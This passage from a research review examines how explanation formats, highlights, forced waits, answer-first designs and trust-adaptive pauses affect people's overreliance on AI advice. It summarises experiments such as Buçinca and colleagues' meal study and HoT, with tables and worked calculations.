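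People's preferences can also be a poor guide to what helps them. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026), 12 people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents, using AI answers that sometimes contained errors. They had five minutes for each AI answer and could open the documents to check it. Some versions of the screen highlighted sentences that the same AI model had marked as doubtful in a separate check.

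| What people saw | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for any doubtful sentence | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

Participants tended to rank the version with written explanations as the most useful, although it brought no measurable gain over the colours alone. The study had only 12 participants, which is too few to rule out a small benefit from the explanations. On the watch, people were less satisfied with the quick icons than with the slower paragraph.

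### Does a quick explanation create false confidence?

The main objection to brief explanations is that they may save time by making people feel sure too soon. Xuan and colleagues found that people misread easily understood explanations most, which is one reason for concern. An experiment in *HoT* (2025) provides more direct evidence.

HoT prompts a language model to mark the key facts in a question, then mark them again where it uses them in its answer. In the experiment, 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, while others saw the same text without them.

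The highlights cut the average time per answer from 62 seconds to 47. Students who saw them recognised more of the right answers (84% compared with 79%) but fewer of the wrong ones (55% compared with 72%). If the published spreads measure variation between students, the drop for wrong answers is probably real, but the gain for right ones could easily be due to chance.

Most AI systems are right more than half the time, so the overall effect depends on how often the AI errs. Applying the students' rates to 100 answers, of which 80 are right, gives:

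| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| Right answers rejected | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| All mistakes | 22.5 | 21.4 |
| Time taken | 104 minutes | 79 minutes |

Fok and Weld recommend judging a person and an AI by their overall performance as a team. By that standard, the highlights help slightly here, and they would help whenever the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. But people using the highlights also accept about 60% more of the AI's mistakes. A student checking homework might tolerate that to save time, but a pharmacist probably shouldn't.

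Defenders of brief explanations can reply that longer ones also mislead. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people seemed to tell right predictions from wrong ones best when they saw no explanation. The highlights in *HoT* also left the text at its full length, so the experiment shows a danger of quicker reading, not of brevity.

The effect of a short cue depends on what it draws attention to. HoT's highlights mark the facts that support an answer, which makes the answer look well founded even when the reasoning is wrong. The colours in Kamei and colleagues' study mark sentences that may be false, which gives people a reason to check. Participants opened the source documents about 12 times per 20 answers when they saw two colours alone, and nine times when they also saw written explanations. The evidence for this difference is weak, but some participants said the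 explanations saved them from looking at the documents.

The usefulness of warning cues depends on the accuracy of the system that produces them. The system in that study classified about 97% of sentences correctly. When the researchers reversed its labels for some answers, people got 79% of the quiz questions right, compared with 90% for answers with correct labels. The two sets contained different questions, so the wrong labels may not account for the whole gap.

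### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would compare a short explanation, a long explanation and no explanation, each with and without a time limit. It would report the results for right and wrong advice separately, as *HoT* did. Because a short explanation usually leaves something out, the test would also need to separate the effect of length from the effect of content, for example by adding a version that contains only the facts in the short explanation but takes longer to read.

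Researchers would also compare people's confidence with how well they predict the AI's answers and notice what the explanation leaves out. If a short explanation raised people's confidence without changing how well they did, it would have deepened an illusion of understanding, even if they didn't follow wrong advice more often.

Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice. One applicant repays and the other doesn't, so a study that scores only outcomes would treat following the advice as right in one case and wrong in the other. Fok and Weld suggest asking instead whether the person had good reason to expect the AI's decision to be better than their own. A researcher could avoid the problem by using only tasks with certain answers, but would then learn little about decisions with uncertain outcomes, such as loans. The test should therefore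 include both kinds of task.

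## Does slowing users down help?

A designer can change how the user receives the advice instead of making the explanation quicker to read. The tool might hold back its recommendation for half a minute, or ask the pharmacist for her own decision first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they can accept the advice. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit framework, cognitive forcing raises the effort of accepting advice without thought.

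In 2021, Naiseh and colleagues proposed what they call friction for clinicians who skip or misread explanations. They treat it as a nudge, a small design change that steers people without removing their options. *Explainable recommendation* also includes friction among its five design principles, along with engaging users, challenging their habits, guiding their attention and supporting their learning. The friction paper is only a preliminary study of the idea's potential, so the main evidence on slowing people down comes from other teams.

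### Three ways to make people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Online workers in the United States saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. Guessing at random would identify the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and make the best swap about 1% of the time.

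A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised in a meal and suggested four swaps, showing how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. In a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Participants could catch this mistake by comparing the AI's list with the plate, so the explanation was fairly easy to check.

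The researchers compared three forcing designs:

- **Answer first.** Participants made their own choice, then saw the advice and could revise.
- **On demand.** The advice appeared only if participants clicked a button to see it.
- **Wait.** A message announced that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

In two ordinary designs the advice and explanation appeared immediately, in one of them with a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. Another group of participants had no AI. Each person worked with two designs, and the analysis covers 199 people. On the meals where the AI was wrong, they did as follows:

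| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs cut overreliance on the first choice by a quarter, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). But people who used them still found the right ingredient much less often than people who had never seen the wrong advice. For the complete swap, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which one to use.

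Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all the meals. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time with the ordinary designs and 57% with forcing. Since they did so much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. With wrong advice on a quarter of the meals, the approximate rates of finding the ingredient when the AI was right are:

ordinary: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%

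forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

So forcing seems to have made people less likely to follow good advice, but it reduced their reliance on bad advice by more. On these figures, it raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. The five-point loss is calculated from rounded averages, and Buçinca and colleagues didn't test it. But it suggests that the same design could help users of a mediocre tool and slightly harm users of a very good one.

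The experiment is known for a trade-off in which the designs that reduced overreliance most were the ones people liked least, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). They trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant, and they found the task no harder. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This correlation could arise because forcing annoys people as it helps them, or because people who trust an AI follow more of its mistakes.

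Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised high scorers' rate of making the best swap from 2% to 11%, while low scorers' rise from 3% to about 6% could be chance. The groups were much closer on finding the ingredient, rising from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. Overreliance fell by about a quarter in each group, from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers, although only the first drop was statistically significant. The researchers don't report a direct test of whether the two groups benefited differently, so the inequality is less certain than the paper's summary suggests.

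The study didn't test whether the 30-second delay helped participants understand the explanations better. A participant could have used the delay to study the plate and then rejected the AI's advice without reading its explanation.

### When answering first backfires

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) report the clearest result against forcing in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They gave 298 people the student drop-out task from their 2025 study. Half saw the AI's advice immediately, and half gave their own answer before seeing it. In each half, some also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction, highlighted in red or green.

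Answering before seeing the AI's advice increased overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the odds that people ended up with its answer were about 1.6 times as high as in the advice-first design (p = 0.001), whether or not they saw an explanation. Overall agreement with the AI was also slightly higher, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The researchers had wondered whether low stakes would distort the result, because participants got a flat fee and no feedback until the end. But participants who didn't care should have accepted the advice at once when they saw it first and kept their own answer when they answered first. Both behaviours would have made answering first look protective. Instead, people who had already spent time on a case seemed more open to the AI's advice.

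The finding depends on only four wrong recommendations, the same four for everyone, and something about those four students may have made the AI's answer persuasive on a second look. The answer-first groups also match two groups in the team's 2025 study in size, task and AI, so they are probably the same people. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence about how people revise their answers.

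The design also changed how explanations affected reported trust. People who saw explanations reported higher trust with the answer-first design (3.34 out of 5) than with the advice-first design (3.09), while people who saw none reported about the same trust with both. A hospital that tested its explanations in one design and then installed the other could therefore see its staff react differently than they did in the test.

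Answering first seems to have had the opposite effect on veterinary radiologists. According to Spillner and colleagues, *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. They revised only a few of their provisional diagnoses. When radiologists found something the AI hadn't flagged, those who saw its advice first asked for a second opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. These rates are imprecise, but they fit the paper's suggestion that the advice-first group may have considered the AI's findings more carefully. Answering first can protect professionals' own judgement without making them examine the advice more closely.

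The results may conflict partly because people have better reasons for their first answer in some tasks than in others. Someone who has noticed bread on a plate has a specific reason to reject a list without bread. But a guess that a student will graduate, made by weighing grades against debts, may give someone no specific reason to reject a different answer, so they may be easily talked out of the guess. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same people both kinds of task.

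Forcing has also failed with a more serious decision, judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about this risk. The designs did particularly little for people with a low need for cognition. This supports Buçinca and colleagues' concern about who benefits from forcing, though their own figures on this were mixed.

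### Questions instead of delays

When people have to wait or answer first, they still decide what to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested giving people specific questions to consider. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, one of them based on a long set of product reviews, with an AI that produced a plan listing the steps it would follow and a draft. Some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before judging whether the draft was ready to use.

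One group answered questions about what the plan took for granted. For example, a plan to summarise the most common complaints assumes that common complaints matter more than rare but dangerous ones. A second group answered questions about how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth answered none.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to the mental effort people reported. Answering both sets was no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their preferences again didn't match what worked. This result is more encouraging than most of those for plain delays, and it is relevant to explanations because a plan is a kind of explanation that shows how the AI intends to reach its answer. But the right answer is less clear when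 judging a draft than when catching a wrong dose, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same questions would help with a single recommendation.

### What a slow machine does to trust

Park (2020) points out in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* that designers have long treated a quick response as a sign of a good system. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) varied how long an algorithm took to give advice on simple visual tasks. When the algorithm was slower, people followed a good one more and a bad one "somewhat less". In interviews, participants said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

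A remedy should produce this pattern, but the effect on bad advice was the smaller one. People doing a visual task can also work out their own estimate while they wait, but a loan officer who has already read the application might not use the wait to think about it further.

A delay can also make people trust an algorithm less. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them, while slowness had the opposite effect for human predictions. A tool that is usually right could lose users' trust just because its designers added a pause.

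People may judge how thoughtful a chatbot is by how long it takes to respond, as they do with humans. Washington Square News (2026) reported an experiment in which participants received the same chatbot answers after two, nine or 20 seconds. Those who waited only two seconds were more likely to find the answers less thoughtful. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* raises the concern that people may put undue trust in slow systems.

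A delay before the machine shows its advice can make people trust it too little in one setting and too much in another, regardless of whether the advice is right. One way to avoid this is to show the advice immediately and delay the user's decision instead. Users then can't take the pause as a sign that the machine is working hard, but they lose the chance to think before the advice influences them.

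### Slowing only the people who need it

*Adjust for Trust* tested such a pause, but only when users' trust was high. In the experiments, people answered a question, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided whether to switch. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from zero to ten.

The researchers first looked at how trust in the AI related to users' next decision. In one group, 20 doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from lists of symptoms. When their own diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected a correct one 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. High trust may not have caused the extra mistakes. The researchers pooled decisions from all the doctors, so a few who always trusted the AI and often followed it could account for much of the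 difference.

The researchers tested the pause on members of the public answering school science questions, not on the doctors. Each group had about 30 people. Whenever someone's trust was above eight, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message before the advice that the AI was thinking didn't help people accept more good advice.

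When the doctors' trust was high, they instead received "counter-explanations", which gave one or two reasons why the AI's diagnosis might be wrong. These reduced overreliance at high trust by 10% to 23% across the doctors and two groups answering science questions. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse than if they had seen none. The researchers suggest that people stop examining something that is always there. But they didn't test a pause on every question, so they can't show that occasional pauses work better.

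Timing pauses and explanations by a user's trust also requires knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Participants reported their trust after every question, which a busy pharmacist wouldn't do, and they found out immediately whether the AI had been right, which she often can't. The researchers also tried to estimate trust from what happened during the session, without asking. Their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none of their methods was good at detecting the moments of very high or low trust when a pause or explanation was due.

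A designer could also adapt the system to the relative ability of the user and the AI. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) estimated how likely each was to be right about a case. One of its three methods showed people both estimates, and another changed the order of work based on the estimates. Together, the methods reduced overtrust in the AI without causing undertrust.

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, added an extra step before people could see an AI's answer, but only on topics where they knew more than the AI. A hundred people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and could press a button to see a language model's answer. In the friction group, anyone who had beaten the model on a topic in a short quiz had to press a second button to confirm that they really wanted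 to see its answer on that topic. They also saw how many questions out of ten they and the model could each expect to get right.

People in the friction group looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. But they also looked less often in biology, where nobody had outperformed the model and nobody saw the second button. They rated the model's accuracy lower on every topic, so they may have assumed that an AI that was weak at mathematics was weak at biology too. Any remedy that targets particular cases carries this risk, because users may take a warning about one case as information about the whole tool.

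Collins and colleagues describe the fall in clicks as a reduction in overreliance, but fewer clicks doesn't necessarily mean that people followed wrong advice less often. They didn't record what people would have answered without the model, and some participants had clicked only out of curiosity or to check an answer. The quiz also measured expertise only roughly, because it had just five questions per topic. Someone who can answer 60% of the questions on a topic has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of the five right.

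Targeting is still worth the trouble if it works, because a pause takes the same time whether or not it prevents a mistake. Suppose that two pharmacists each check 100 prescriptions with a tool that is wrong about 20 of them. One follows 12 of the mistakes and the other follows four. If a ten-second pause prevents a quarter of these, as forcing did with the meals, then:

| Who pauses | Mistakes prevented | Time spent | Time per mistake prevented |
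|---|---|---|---|
| Both pharmacists, every time | 4 | 2,000 seconds | 500 seconds |
| The first pharmacist, every time | 3 | 1,000 seconds | 333 seconds |
| The first pharmacist, on the 20 least certain cases | 1.5 | 200 seconds | 133 seconds |

The last row assumes that half of the tool's mistakes are among the 20 cases where it is least certain. Each step makes the pause more efficient but lets more mistakes through. A hospital worried about a rare but fatal error might reasonably prefer the first row. The last row also offers no protection against mistakes the tool makes with high confidence, which may be the ones people most need help catching.

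### What survives when time is short

Most of these experiments let people take as long as they liked. This matters because a forced wait uses up time that hurried people don't have. La Rosa and Beretta (2025) warn in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* that making people wait, answer first or ask for advice may be ineffective or even counterproductive when time is critical. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this warning.

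The best evidence against them comes from the alien clinic, where people with timers followed faulty advice less often if they answered first, though each puzzle took about a third longer. Without timers, answering first added only three seconds. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, people who answered first took 16.4 minutes over the whole study and the others took 13.8, or about ten seconds less per student. Among the veterinary radiologists, answering first took no longer on average. How much time answering first adds seems to depend on whether people would have worked out an answer anyway.

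The same is true of a wait. Suppose the pharmacist has 60 seconds for a check that takes 60 seconds, and the tool holds its advice back for 30. If she spends those 30 seconds reading the patient's record, as she would have anyway, the wait adds no time. If she normally reads the record for only 20 seconds before she needs the advice, the check now takes 70 seconds and the time-pressure ratio rises from zero to (70 − 60) / 70, or 0.14. If she has nothing to do until the advice appears, the check takes 90 seconds and the ratio rises to 0.33. She can't skip a wait as she could an explanation, so she may make up the time by rushing the decision afterwards.

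The other threat is habit. La Rosa and Beretta note that badly designed or excessive friction can frustrate people and that they may get used to it. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which cognitive forcing made people defer to the machine more, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. Over time, people could click through a second button without reading it, or enter any first answer to get to the advice. A wait is harder to get around, but after a month the pharmacist may have learned to check her messages during it.

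None of the experiments described here lasted long enough to find out. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took 15 minutes on average, and the longest series in *Adjust for Trust* was 30 questions. A trial would have to track people for weeks in their ordinary work and compare how much wrong advice they followed at the start and at the end.

### The remedies side by side

The table includes remedies from earlier sections. The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the rows by size of effect. Each pair of figures shows the result without the remedy, then with it.

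| Remedy | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Time cost | Tested under time pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three forcing designs, meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 64% → 48% | about 72% → 67% | 30 seconds for the wait | No |
| Answer first, alien clinic (Swaroop and colleagues) | 59% → 44% of faulty advice, with timers | Average score about the same | 14 seconds per puzzle, with timers | Yes |
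| Answer first, student cases (Spillner and colleagues) | Odds about 1.6 times as high | Agreement overall slightly higher, possibly by chance | About 10 seconds per case | No |
| Slow algorithm (Park and colleagues) | Somewhat less | More | The added delay | No |
| Second click with a reminder (Collins and colleagues) | Not measured | Not measured | One click and a short message | No |
| Ten-second pause at high trust (*Adjust for Trust*) | Less | Any loss was smaller than the gain | 10 seconds when used | No |
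| Counter-explanations at high trust (*Adjust for Trust*) | 10–23% less | Any loss was smaller than the gain | Reading time | No |
| Rewards with feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 80% → 58% | Slightly more | Not measured | No |
| Highlighted facts (*HoT*) | 28% → 45% | 79% → 84% | Saved 15 seconds per answer | Only a two-minute limit |
| Chatbot that teaches an explanation's limits (*Explanation Navigator*) | Not measured | Not measured | About six minutes, once | No |
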